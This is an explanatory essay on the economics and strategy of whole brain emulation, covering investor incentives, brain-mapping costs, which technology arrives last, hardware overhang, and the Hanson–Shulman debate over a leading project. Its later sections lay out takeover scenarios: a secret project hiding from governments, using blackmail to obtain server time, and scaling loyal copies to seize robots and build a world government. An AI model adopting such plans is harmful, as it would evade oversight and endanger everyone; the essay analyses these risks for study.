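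Investors can also pay in stages and stop after a failure. Suppose a project needs $100 million for a fly, $1 billion for a mouse and $30 billion for a human, and that the chances of success at the three stages are 20, 20 and 25 per cent, or 1 per cent overall. Completing all three stages would cost $31.1 billion, but most attempts would end early, so the expected cost is $1.5 billion. If the mouse stage is paid for in eight years and the human stage in fifteen, discounting at 20 per cent a year reduces the expected cost to about $220 million today. If earnings arrive in twenty years, an investor who keeps 1 per cent of $100 trillion would have expected earnings worth about $260 million today. The investment would be barely worthwhile, and a share of 0.8 per cent would be too small to justify it.

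### When money might lose its value

The discussion so far has assumed that investors value profit whatever else happens. Miller dropped that assumption in work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. He described an AGI firm's prospects in *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The firm could fail and lose its investors' money, succeed and make them rich, or set off a "foom" that makes money worthless, whether because scarcity ends or because humanity is wiped out.

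He compared investing in such a firm to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. You should stake everything you have, because if you lose the bet you won't be around to miss the money. An investor who reasons this way ignores the futures in which money has no value and asks how likely the firm is to succeed in the rest. If r is the chance of riches and u the chance of ordinary failure, the figure she uses is

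r / (r + u)

If a firm has a 1 per cent chance of riches and a 99 per cent chance of ordinary failure, the investor sees a 1 per cent chance of being paid. Suppose the firm switches to a dangerous plan that keeps the 1 per cent chance of riches but turns 90 of the 99 points of failure into catastrophe. Because she counts only the outcomes without catastrophe, she now sees a 10 per cent chance of being paid. On the ten-year terms used earlier, she would pay up to $16 billion instead of $1.6 billion, although the plan is far worse for the world. Miller warned in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, the 2012 book chapter behind the interview, that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for keeping AGI friendly.

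The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project, whereas betting on an asteroid strike doesn't affect whether it happens. Miller replied with a story about a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation. Any one investor can expect the miners to find the money elsewhere, or another company to dig, so she bears the risk whether or not she invests and may as well share in the profits. In the terms of the previous section, her influence on the catastrophe is close to zero. The argument fails for an investor whose refusal would stop the project.

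Hanson replied in print that the logic was correct but that the assumptions were "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagined one public company building the whole system so quickly that nobody else could react. Hanson expected an industry in which each firm makes a small part and competes with several others. He also thought a private firm would be more likely to own an ambitious, risky project. By his figures, a controlling shareholder manages 83 per cent of private firms, and such an owner would consider the scenarios that a share price leaves out. Considering them helps only if the owner thinks she can prevent the catastrophe. If she expects rivals to go ahead without her, she is in the same position as the small investor at the mine.

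Miller's argument about fooms applies only partly to emulation. He had in mind an AGI that improves itself within days by rewriting code that is easy to change and test, whereas an emulation's code would copy a brain that its makers might not understand. Yudkowsky, who expected that AI could improve itself very fast, listed the difficulty of modifying emulated brains among their disadvantages. Emulated engineers might later build such an AGI, but that would be a further step with its own probability.

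Money could lose its value in slower ways, through war or a collapse of property rights. In a comment included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Shulman says that a chief executive who expected emulations to upset the economic system soon after their release would have little profit motive to release them. The danger gives her a reason not to go ahead because she could stop the release, but it doesn't affect a small investor's decision, because he can't. If property rights survive, as Hanson assumes, the distortion mostly disappears. Profits from emulation might even be worth more than usual to someone who had lived on wages, because they would arrive as wages fell.

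The point about influence carries over best because it doesn't depend on an explosion of any kind. A pension fund that owns half a per cent of a scanning company would be almost no safer if it sold its shares to someone else.

### What brain maps cost

The first large expense on the way to a human emulation is mapping a mouse brain. Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, estimated the cost in 2023. According to Asimov Press, it put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and human proofreading at another $7–21 billion. The whole project might take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, which works out at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Most of the estimated cost was therefore wages.

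Payne argues that the new methods could cut the total cost at least a hundredfold, and in December 2024 he thought a whole mouse map possible within five years. E11 Bio's technique makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, a barcode that lets software tell neighbouring cells apart without human help. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold. Its essay concludes that the map could cost $100 million, but later gives "the low hundreds of millions" for the first one. The higher figure is easier to defend, because dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by eighty leaves roughly $90–260 million before imaging costs. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain by either method, and Payne's organisation needs funders to believe in the low price.

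A brain map is only one part of an emulation. In one essay, Asimov Press suggests that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one tens of billions by the late 2040s, but warns that costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later. It also estimates that a first human brain map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, so the budget for the full emulation depends on those prices continuing to fall.

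Hanson's investors also want to buy something different from the first emulations that the Asimov Press essay predicts. Those would combine data from many brains and be generic, without any one person's memories. A generic brain could be useful for medical research, but it would not have a lawyer's training. Copies of individuals, which could replace skilled workers right away, would cost more, and the essay gives no price for them.

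### Who pays now

Public bodies and charities have paid for much of the work so far. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013, had roughly €1 billion over a decade. It took up the goals of an earlier project, Blue Brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website says Blue Brain produced useful tools, but several of its aims proved harder than expected. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health began a programme in 2023 to map about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) warned that American funding cuts threatened a wide range of research. In 2024, Wellcome made an award to a Cambridge laboratory that wants to map complete vertebrate brains (Wellcome, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*).

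E11 Bio also runs on philanthropy. It is a focused research organisation, a kind of non-profit start-up with a fixed technical goal. The newsletter article *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* says such organisations typically start with $50–100 million for five to seven years. Among large companies, Google Research is helping to map a small part of a mouse brain. It compares the work to the early days of the Human Genome Project, when scientists sequenced a small portion of the genome while they improved their methods.

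Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, is the clearest case of private investors paying for emulation itself. Untapped Ventures, one of its backers, announced a $3.5 million seed round led by Protocol Labs. By Asimov Press's estimate, the mouse emulation Eon plans next would cost nearly 300 times that amount. The announcement also refers to the "recent completion of a mouse brain map" with about 75 million neurons, but no such map exists. If a firm that studied the field closely enough to invest can make that mistake, Hanson's worry about telling good claims from bad ones looks justified.

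Private investors are willing to spend far more on brain technology that is closer to a product. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports a funding round 72 times the size of Eon's. Science Corp., which is commercialising an implant for blindness, raised $230 million in March 2026, and Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) puts total investment in the six major American implant companies at more than $2 billion. These firms also face long delays, but they can identify patients who might use their products, and their investors do not have to believe in human emulation.

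This pattern is compatible with Hanson's prediction but doesn't test it. His threshold amounts to about $1 billion for each percentage point of estimated chance of success. A $30 billion human project would therefore attract many groups only if they gave it at least a 30 per cent chance, and nobody has shown that the chance is that high. The absence of dozens of competitors is therefore little evidence for or against his prediction. Hanson's post also leaves out charities and public programmes, which are now bringing the price down. Their maps and methods are largely public goods, so private investors who arrive later will have less to pay for.

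Falling prices give those investors another reason to wait. If Payne is right, a mouse map that cost $10 billion in 2024 would cost $100 million by the end of 2029, so anyone who could postpone buying one should do so. But the saving depends on someone paying to develop the cheaper methods. A convincing mouse emulation would allow a better test of Hanson's view, because it would remove much of the disbelief and leave mainly imitation and delay to deter investors. If the price of a human project then fell below his threshold and hardly anyone attempted one, his prediction would be wrong.

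## How does the last missing technology affect the race?

A working emulation needs a brain scan, cell models and a computer. The technology that matures last affects how many projects succeed at about the same time and how much warning everyone else gets. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that if computers come last, the transition will have many participants and people will see it coming. If scanning comes last, he expects people to see it coming, but with few participants. If cell models come last, he expects few participants and a surprise. The cases also differ in the likely lead, the time between the first project's success and that of its nearest rival.

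### When computers come last

If scanning and cell models already work and only computing power is missing, laboratories would be running emulated mice, and researchers would know roughly how much computing a human emulation needs. Chip prices are public, so investors and governments could estimate the year in which a human emulation becomes affordable. Sandberg also expects plenty of warning in this case, because emulations of small animals would show that the method works before anyone could afford to emulate a person.

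Many projects would be close to success, since all of them would be waiting for the same fall in prices. The richest would get there first. If the cost of computing halves every d years, a project with budget B₁ beats a rival with budget B₂ by this many years:

d · log₂(B₁ / B₂)

If costs halve every two years, a project with twice its rival's budget leads by two years, and one with ten times the budget leads by nearly seven. Both leads are longer than the one of about a year that Hanson (2008) thought plausible in *Emulations Go Foom*. But a rival could close the gap by raising more money, and Hanson expected news of even a very expensive emulation to attract enormous investment. The lead would also be worth little at first, because one emulation would use up the leader's whole budget. That emulation might also be slow. Running at a tenth of human speed takes about a tenth of the computing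 power, so a project that accepted this speed could succeed nearly seven years sooner.

A far-sighted firm would therefore care less about the first demonstration than about the year when emulations become cheaper than human workers, and would reserve chips and electricity for that year. In most of Sandberg's simulations, an emulation uses far more energy than a brain, so the supply of electricity could limit early emulations. Hanson expects the first cities that support emulations to gain an advantage, and cheap electricity would help a city become one of them. A state would have a rough timetable, and could pass laws on copying emulations while few were worth copying.

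### When scanning comes last

In this case computers are cheap and cell models work in animals, but nobody has scanned a human brain in enough detail. One possible method is expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post whose author used an AI model for many of the calculations, estimates that scanning one human brain this way in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Suppliers and rivals would notice a project of that size, and only a few firms or states could pay for one.

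The lead would depend on the size of the scanning plants. Twice as many microscopes can scan a brain in half the time, although chemical preparation takes several weeks regardless. If two projects start on the same day, one with 16,000 microscopes and the other with 8,000, the first finishes a year ahead. During that year, it has the only human emulation and can run copies of it on cheap computers.

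Sandberg notes that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains might become the templates for many emulations. Asimov Press expects each human brain map after the first to cost tens of billions of dollars at today's equipment prices. A far-sighted firm would order microscopes early and choose carefully whom to scan. A state that did not want one firm to own all the scans could pay for a shared scanning centre and license its scans to several firms, which would let more firms take part in the transition.

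### When cell models come last

If the missing part is knowledge, few people may realise that a breakthrough is close. Sandberg warns that it could come after a long period in which society saw no progress and stopped paying attention. Researchers might not foresee it either. To estimate how long the work will take, they need to compare it with similar projects, but they may not know which projects are similar until they have solved much of the problem.

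One project might be close to a breakthrough, or ten might be held up by the same missing idea. Rivals would already have scans and computers, so how long a leader stayed ahead would depend mainly on secrecy. A leaked set of equations and settings could let rivals with a similar approach catch up in weeks, while those with a very different approach would have to retool first. Shulman, commenting on Hanson's post, said that organisations quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armies keep them much longer when the people involved support the aim. His example was the Manhattan Project, which kept its secrets from the Nazis better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism.

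A firm can prepare for a surprise breakthrough by storing brain scans and arranging short-notice access to computers, so that it can use the discovery no matter who makes it. Because a state cannot wait for a reliable forecast, it needs a plan that takes effect when an agreed event occurs, such as the first emulated mouse that can learn.

Hanson's advice to speed up research on cell models makes sense because doing so reduces the chance that they will be the last technology to arrive. An actor with modest influence could follow this advice without persuading anyone to hold back.

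### How a hardware overhang arises

If scanning or cell models come last, computers powerful enough for emulation may already have been affordable for years. This creates a hardware overhang, meaning there is already enough computing power to run many emulations, or very fast ones, as soon as the missing technology arrives.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has $1 billion to spend on hardware and each emulation costs $100 million to run today. The project could afford 10 emulations, but the cell models don't work yet. By the time they do, computing costs have fallen a thousandfold, so the same $1 billion could run 10,000 emulations at $100,000 each, or 10 emulations at about a thousand times the speed.

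An overhang removes the slow build-up that would happen if the cell models were ready today. In that case, the same budget would run 10 emulations at first, and the number would double every two years, reaching 10,000 after about twenty years.

An overhang could also speed up further research. In the 2008 debate, Shulman treated the growth of knowledge about emulation design as a project's hardware multiplied by the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. By that measure, a project with a thousandfold overhang starts with a thousand times the research effort. Hanson replied that a project that is good at making emulations is not necessarily good at making them cheaper.

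### Would delay help?

In 1994 Hanson used similar reasoning to argue against delaying emulation. Computers would keep improving during a political delay, so copies and fast minds would be cheaper when emulation arrived. The transition would then be more sudden, which he thought would increase the risk of military and social instability.

He also expected delay to increase inequality. If copying an emulation costs much less than scanning another person, or if even the earliest emulations run very fast, latecomers will struggle to compete with the first emulations' greater experience, lower costs and proven record. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. Each year of delay would strengthen their advantage, because computing would get cheaper and so reduce the cost of copying emulations and running them fast.

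Hanson reached the opposite conclusion about nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) in a footnote. Ordinary manufacturing would improve during a delay, so the new machines would be a smaller advance over it. The case against delaying emulation therefore depends on what improves during the delay.

This argument assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper. A ten-year delay makes an existing overhang 32 times larger if costs halve every two years, but only doubles it if they halve every ten years. Better AI chips may also help emulation less than their headline speeds suggest. According to the LessWrong post, brain simulations can't use tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, and the main constraint is memory.

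A delay may not create an overhang. If affordable computers are fifteen years away and cell models are five years away, delaying the cell models by ten years would not change the date of the first emulation, and there would still be no spare computing power when it arrived.

Hanson also gives little weight to what people could do with the extra time. Yet in the same essay he advises readers to diversify their assets and help develop institutions that would let everyone gain from the transition, both of which take years. Sandberg thinks adapting to emulation may require decades of worldwide effort.

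Some preparations would not keep pace with a growing overhang. A retraining scheme, for example, is unlikely to grow 32-fold in ten years. But a law that gives each emulation a veto over copying can apply to 10,000 emulations as easily as to 10, and a pension fund that owns shares in computer makers gains when there are more emulations. Delay is therefore more useful for settling rules and ownership than for expanding services.

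People might still waste the time, since most have little reason to work on the transition. Hanson's conclusion is strongest if computing keeps improving and nobody prepares, and weaker if a government announces a delay with a list of laws to pass before it ends.

### Secure computers and open research

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) also concludes that developing emulation earlier is probably safer, because slower processors would make the impact more gradual. It suggests, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

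This proposal and Hanson's advice address different dangers, but they seem to conflict because scanning first could leave cell models until last and produce the surprise he describes. A thousand stored scans would let the first project emulate a thousand different people instead of copying one or two, which might limit the advantage of the first few minds. Stored scans would not stop one firm from owning all the emulations, or give anyone more warning.

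Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the danger depends on whether the owners of computers can keep control of their processing time. If they can, a project can run only as many emulations as it can pay for. If processing time is easy to steal, a group with very little money could run emulations on other people's machines. In the earlier illustration, a thief who seized a thousand times as much hardware as the project could afford would have 10,000 emulations without waiting for prices to fall. Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to destabilise relations between states more if such theft is easy.

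Security also determines whether open research helps. If computers are secure, publishing the methods lets other projects follow the leader closely, and the cost of hardware still limits what each can do. If computers are deeply insecure, publishing the methods gives them to people who can steal the hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg see some reason to expect adequate security and tentatively recommend open science and open-source software. However, a project can always publish later but can't take back what it has published, which is a reason to hold back the most dangerous parts while security remains doubtful.

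### Sandberg's estimates

Sandberg's Monte Carlo model roughly estimates the order in which the technologies arrive and the size of the overhang. Each run draws a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future path for computing costs, and a level of biological detail, which determines how much computing an emulation needs. Serious scanning research begins at a random date within thirty years of 2014 and typically takes about a decade to succeed. Cell modelling, which he calls neuroscience, starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more. Emulation arrives when all three technologies are ready.

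He ran 100,000 scenarios with computing data from Koh and Magee, then tried older data from Nordhaus and a simple exponential trend that never levels off.

| Computing data | Computers last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Median date, if WBE arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee | 56% | 8% | 35% | 2064 |
| Nordhaus | 32% | 17% | 51% | 2059 |
| Exponential trend | Usually | Seldom | Seldom | 2115 |

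The most likely order of the technologies changes with the data, so the model can't show which will come last. The low figures for scanning also depend heavily on Sandberg's assumptions. He gave scanning a fairly predictable timetable and no cost limit, although a first human brain map could cost far more than the largest hardware budget in his model.

Sandberg measures the overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run when the first one arrives. If computers come last, that number is between 0.001 and 1, because a single emulation uses the whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the most typical results are below 1,000, but about a quarter of the cases reach several billion. The most extreme results assume both an unexpectedly simple brain and a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg doubts how plausible they are. He describes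 the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. Its results are a reason to take a large overhang seriously, but they don't show how likely one is.

### Which technology looks likely to come last?

Computing is no longer the main technical obstacle, but it is still far too expensive for an emulation to compete with a human worker. The LessWrong post estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors. It calculates that the 40 million H100s, or their equivalent, forecast to exist by the end of 2026 could together run about 2,000 emulations. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per processor per hour, an emulation using 20,000 processors would cost $60,000 an hour. If the biology were ready now, computers would be the last obstacle to cheap emulations, and the transition would probably be broad.

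A thousandfold fall in cost would bring the price down to $60 an hour, which would happen around 2046 if costs halved every two years. There would be hardly any overhang if the first human emulation arrived in the late 2040s, Asimov Press's optimistic date, but more than a thousandfold overhang if it arrived 20 years later. The hardware estimate is also uncertain. The post's simplest calculation gives about 200,000 processors, and its lower figure assumes programming savings that nobody has demonstrated on a working human emulation.

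The biological evidence suggests that cell models are the harder problem, because recordings from living brains are still limited. The best recordings of a worm's nervous system cover about half of its 300 neurons for a few minutes. In larger animals, optical methods can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Asimov Press estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion measurements a second and a human brain 17.2 trillion. It expects modellers to increasingly infer activity from a dead brain's structure and molecules, but calls this approach speculative.

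Learning may be even harder to emulate. To find out how a synapse changes over several days, researchers would need to observe it repeatedly in a living brain, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Without rules for learning, an emulation could not learn a job. The LessWrong post suggests that it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but would form no new memories.

Scanning has a clearer path. The post estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $100 billion with current electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion if engineers can combine expansion microscopy with faster optics. But according to the post, it is unclear whether scanning or cell models will be the bottleneck.

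On this evidence, cell models are somewhat more likely to come last, but their arrival may not surprise everyone. Researchers plan to emulate flies, fish larvae and mice before people. If the cell models that work in a mouse also work in a human, most of the remaining effort will go into scanning a human brain, which rivals can watch. A complete surprise is more likely if someone already has detailed human scans when researchers develop working cell models. An emulated mouse that learns a new maze and remembers it the next day would be a much more important warning than another virtual animal that walks.

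## What would the first successful project do with its lead?

The first working human emulation could lose most of its value as soon as a rival project succeeded. Hanson's 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom" describes the first project's early months. At first its emulation would cost too much to sell, so its engineers would try shortcuts, checking after each one that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expected them to cut costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily before progress slowed. The project would start selling once an emulation cost much less than the wage in some profession whose members were available for scanning.

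Yudkowsky doubted that emulations could easily be made cheaper to run. He compared the task to making an emulated bird vastly cheaper to run without understanding how the bird works. If he is right, emulations would stay expensive for longer, and rivals could catch up before the leader had anything to sell. Hanson himself thought the first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell emulations or to make them really cheap.

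The leader has five main options, which it could combine or try in turn.

| Option | Gain | Risk of theft or seizure | Effect of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell labour | The wages that copies earn, minus the cost of hardware | Theft is hard while copies stay on the project's computers, but sales alert governments | A short lead favours selling at once |
| License the technology | Quick fees, with customers supplying the hardware | Every customer holds a file that someone could steal; seizure achieves less once many firms have it | Most attractive when the lead is nearly over |
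| Merge with rivals | Less price competition | More people know the method, and regulators take notice | A short lead gives the leader more reason to share |
| Keep it secret | Time to make emulations cheaper or better | Low until someone finds out, then severe | Needs a lead long enough to use the improvements |
| Seek political or military power | Control over rivals and over the rules | Governments may seize or attack the project before it is ready | Needs a long lead, or a great deal of spare hardware |

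### Selling, licensing and merging

A project that sells labour can keep its emulations on its own computers, where they do the work customers send in and return the results. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies already sell services while keeping their source code private. A licence puts a complete worker on the customer's machines, where one dishonest employee could copy it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the temptation to steal emulations to be greater than for any existing software, because firms spend much more on labour than on programs. A leader whose nearest rival is a month behind has less to lose from such theft, and licensing might win it customers before the rival catches up.

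When to start selling depends on the lead. Suppose that the project could earn R a month today, that research in secret would raise this figure at a rate of g a month, and that rivals will arrive in L months and wipe out the profit. If it waits t months and then sells until the rivals arrive, it earns about

R · e^(g·t) · (L − t)

This is largest when t = L − 1/g. If research raises the possible profit by about 10 per cent a month, the project should start selling when ten months of its lead remain. With a one-year lead it would wait two months, and with a three-year lead it would wait more than two years. With a six-month lead it should sell at once.

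If customers and new staff would leak the method within four months of the first sale, the project can earn only four months of profit no matter when it starts selling, so it should keep improving its emulations until four months of its lead remain. With a one-year lead, it would work in secret for eight months. But the project would have to know how close its rivals are, because if one of them succeeded in month seven, the leader would have earned nothing.

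A leader can protect its profits by merging with a rival that is close behind. Suppose the leader can earn $10 billion a month until another project succeeds, with the second project six months behind and the third two years behind. Alone, the leader would earn $60 billion. If it merged with the second project, the two could share $240 billion, so both could gain. If the second project were 18 months behind, the leader would earn $180 billion alone and have much less reason to share. In either case, the benefit of merging depends on a long gap before the third project succeeds. With the dozens of competitors that Hanson expected, buying out one might gain the leader only a few weeks.

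### Secrecy and seizure

A private project also has to consider its government. Shulman argued in the comments on Hanson's post that any American or Chinese president who understood emulation would nationalise a firm that was about to release it. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are useful only for war, whereas firms and nations would adopt emulation as they adopt other technologies that lower costs.

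A firm that agrees with Shulman has a reason to hide its success, or to offer its government a partnership while it still has something to bargain with. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman's reply to Hanson, describes how a firm in hiding might pay for its hardware. Its fast emulations could write music, books and computer games, which the firm could sell online through an ordinary company it had quietly bought. The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously, prove its success by answering difficult requests faster than would otherwise be possible, and use promises or blackmail to get time on their server farms.

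The plan would work better for a small project than for a large one. At an illustrative $60 an hour each, 100,000 emulations running day and night would cost about $53 billion a year, more than the world's recorded-music industry earns. People would notice the purchases of electricity and computing time even if they didn't guess who had written the songs. A state project has less need to hide from its own government and can assign itself the machines.

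### Could a short lead become lasting dominance?

Hanson thought the first successful project would not take over the world. Customers would not accept emulations overnight, and the leader might need months or years to win regulatory approval, learn how to sell them and persuade firms to reorganise, while rivals copied it. No single discovery would settle the contest, because most progress would come from thousands of small improvements and success would also depend on suppliers, distributors and regulators. Hanson thought humans had a huge lead over other animals because innovations are hard to pass between species. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their methods leaked to other people. An emulation project might make trillions for its shareholders, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but he could not see how either would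 take it over.

Shulman's case for dominance starts from the moment at which Hanson's project begins to sell. By then an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, so the project can put thousands of copies of its best engineers to work on the emulation software. Their discoveries let the same hardware run more engineers, who make further discoveries. In symbols, his rule that knowledge grows with hardware (h) multiplied by the emulated researchers each unit can run (e) is

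ds/dt = h · e

where s is the number of researcher-years already spent on emulation design. The efficiency e rises with s, and how steeply it rises makes all the difference.

The table shows two possibilities for a project that begins with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, a fixed stock of hardware and a six-month lead. The numbers are invented. Each entry gives the number of emulations the project's hardware can run after six months, as a multiple of the number it could run at the start.

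| Emulated researchers at the start | Efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge | Efficiency rises with the square root of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.6 times | 1.25 times |
| 100,000 | About 150 times | 3.5 times |

Shulman wrote that enough extra hardware would produce an "immediate explosion", as in the lower left of the table. Hanson expected the easy savings to run out quickly, which is closer to the right-hand column. Nobody has run an emulation project, so neither man could measure the relation between knowledge and efficiency.

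The hardware that Shulman's scenario requires doesn't exist yet. According to the LessWrong estimate, all the processors forecast for the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations. If the cost of running an emulation fell a thousandfold, to roughly a skilled worker's wage, the same spending on hardware could run 2 million. A state that controlled a quarter of the machines would then have half a million emulated researchers. As far as hardware is concerned, his scenario is therefore plausible at about the time emulations become worth selling, but a project that succeeded much earlier would not have enough hardware to start it.

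Hanson's main economic objection was about opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $60 an hour to run and customers would pay $150 for that hour. If the project keeps her for its own research, it gives up the $150 a competitor would pay to hire her. Cheap emulations make the project richer, but they don't make its research cheaper than that of other wealthy firms. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

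These arguments assume that emulated labour is on the market. While the method is secret, a rival must pay a human engineer $150 for an hour of work that costs the leader $60. The rental price would also fall if the leader offered 100,000 emulated engineers at once, so it might lose very little income by keeping most of them for research. A rival could borrow money to hire more people, but they still wouldn't know how to build an emulation. Shulman also doubted that lenders could rely on repayment, since a borrower that succeeded completely would no longer have to fear the courts.

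Shulman's argument depends just as much on cooperation. Copies of one engineer would begin with exactly the same aims, so a leader could expand from thousands of staff to millions without recruiting outsiders. Shulman imagined the copies lobbying governments, controlling military robots and watching the population. Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate so well. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked. He thought a profit-seeking project would choose people for their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be fanatically loyal.

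Shulman then argued that Hanson's own forecast required a great deal of obedience, since owners of capital keep their wealth while millions of emulations accept shutdown whenever better-trained ones replace them. If owners can control emulations that well, Shulman said, one project could use the same control to build a world government. Hanson replied that people in many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old, mostly without totalitarian rule. He thought modest precautions, such as replacing copies gradually and checking candidates' records for rebellion, would prevent most revolts. Shulman asked how likely a secret state project with a six-month lead was to take control of the world. Hanson answered that the precautions he had described were nowhere near enough to produce a totalitarian world regime, but he gave no probability.

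Hanson's answer is convincing for a world with many owners, because their separate precautions would not produce a single ruler. It is weaker for the first few months, when there is only one owner.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether anyone would want to use force. Shulman argued that the usual selfish reasons for sparing other people, such as trading with them or taxing them, would weaken once human labour was worth less than it cost to keep a person alive. Hanson thought this reasoning could itself cause a war, because people who assume everyone else is preparing for total war will prepare for it too.

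A leader who did want to conquer would still have to act in the physical world. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed could redesign their own software in days, but concrete would set no faster and factories would still have to wait for parts. The project in Shulman's scenario gets around this by taking over existing robots and vehicles and by hiring or coercing humans. How well this would work depends on how much of an army computers can already control, which neither Shulman nor Hanson tried to estimate. A six-month lead could plausibly produce much better emulations, but lasting rule over armed states would require far more. Shulman promised a detailed model of how a project would get that far but did not provide one in the debate.

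### Whom would the project copy?

The project's choice of people to emulate would affect everything it could do afterwards. Competition would magnify the value of skill. If hardware rents for $10 an hour and one emulation produces $10.50 of work an hour while another produces $10, the owner of the first can bid the rent up to $10.25 and drive the second out of the market. Copies of one person could therefore fill a whole profession because that person was slightly more able than the others.

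Willingness to be copied can matter more than skill. Suppose again that an emulation costs $60 an hour to run. A brilliant lawyer whose work is worth $300 an hour, but who refuses to be copied, earns the project $240 an hour. A competent one whose work is worth $100 an hour, and who agrees to a thousand copies, earns it $40,000 an hour. Shulman thought the best candidates would combine productivity with suitable values and a relaxed view of personal identity. Some people believe that they would survive as long as somebody with their memories and character did. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that he cites, just over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. But the question involved only one successor, so the answers don't show whether philosophers think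 a copy should accept deletion because another copy will carry on.

Trustworthiness becomes more important as the number of copies grows. If each of a thousand copies independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the method, a leak would be almost certain. If each had a one in 10,000 chance, the chance of a leak would be about 10 per cent. Copies of the same person aren't fully independent, so they might all stay loyal or all defect over the same grievance. A project that wanted to preserve its lead would be foolish to choose people to scan on skill alone. Shulman suggested that a chief executive might scan close friends and relatives and test their loyalty again afterwards.

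### Caplan's docile workers

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thought owners would select above all for obedience. His June 2016 criticism of *The Age of Em* on Econlib points out that Hanson predicts emulations' behaviour from that of ordinary humans, although owners would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expected owners to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who would serve without complaint. He also asked why owners wouldn't use hunger, pain and the threat of death to make emulations work harder.

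Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that human workers vary a great deal in how hard they work and how much they submit to a boss. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. Emulations might be somewhat more submissive without becoming robots. He said pain seems to motivate only routine physical labour, and that the best guide to emulations would be the few hundred most productive people alive, whose good work is not obtained by torture.

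In a second Econlib post (2016), Caplan objected that research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He added that past slave owners often punished wastefully because they did not know how much each slave could produce. Owners of emulations would know, since most emulations would descend from a few people whose abilities the owners had measured. Caplan's objection is a good reply to Hanson's point about the research. The Soviet case is much weaker evidence that terror works, because it doesn't show whether the scientists would have worked more slowly for money or out of patriotism.

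In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's further argument that most people would not regard emulations as human, so neither law nor conscience would restrain their creators. Those creators would choose which brains to scan and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment, unless somebody killed them against their will.

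Candidates have that protection only until they are scanned. Afterwards the project holds the scan file and may no longer need anyone's consent. A project that wants hundreds more volunteers has a reason to keep its promises, because they will ask how the earlier ones fared, but that reason is much weaker if the project can fill its market with copies of two people.

Hanson's *My Caplan Turing Test*, an attempt to state Caplan's view, suggests that some humans might enjoy domination enough to force emulations to be extremely docile, even if this made the emulations less productive. In a competitive market, such owners would lose money to kinder ones, but a leading project with no competitors could keep doing this for as long as its lead lasted.

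A project guarding a secret would also have reasons not to choose the most docile candidate. An emulation that obeys whoever is in charge would work just as well for a thief, while a loyal one might refuse. Threats would be a risky way to manage the engineers who maintain the project's software, since even one of them could sabotage the whole project. Caplan concluded that docile emulations would pose no serious threat to humanity. They probably wouldn't rebel, but an owner with a million obedient workers might himself be a threat.

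### From saved copies to superorganisms

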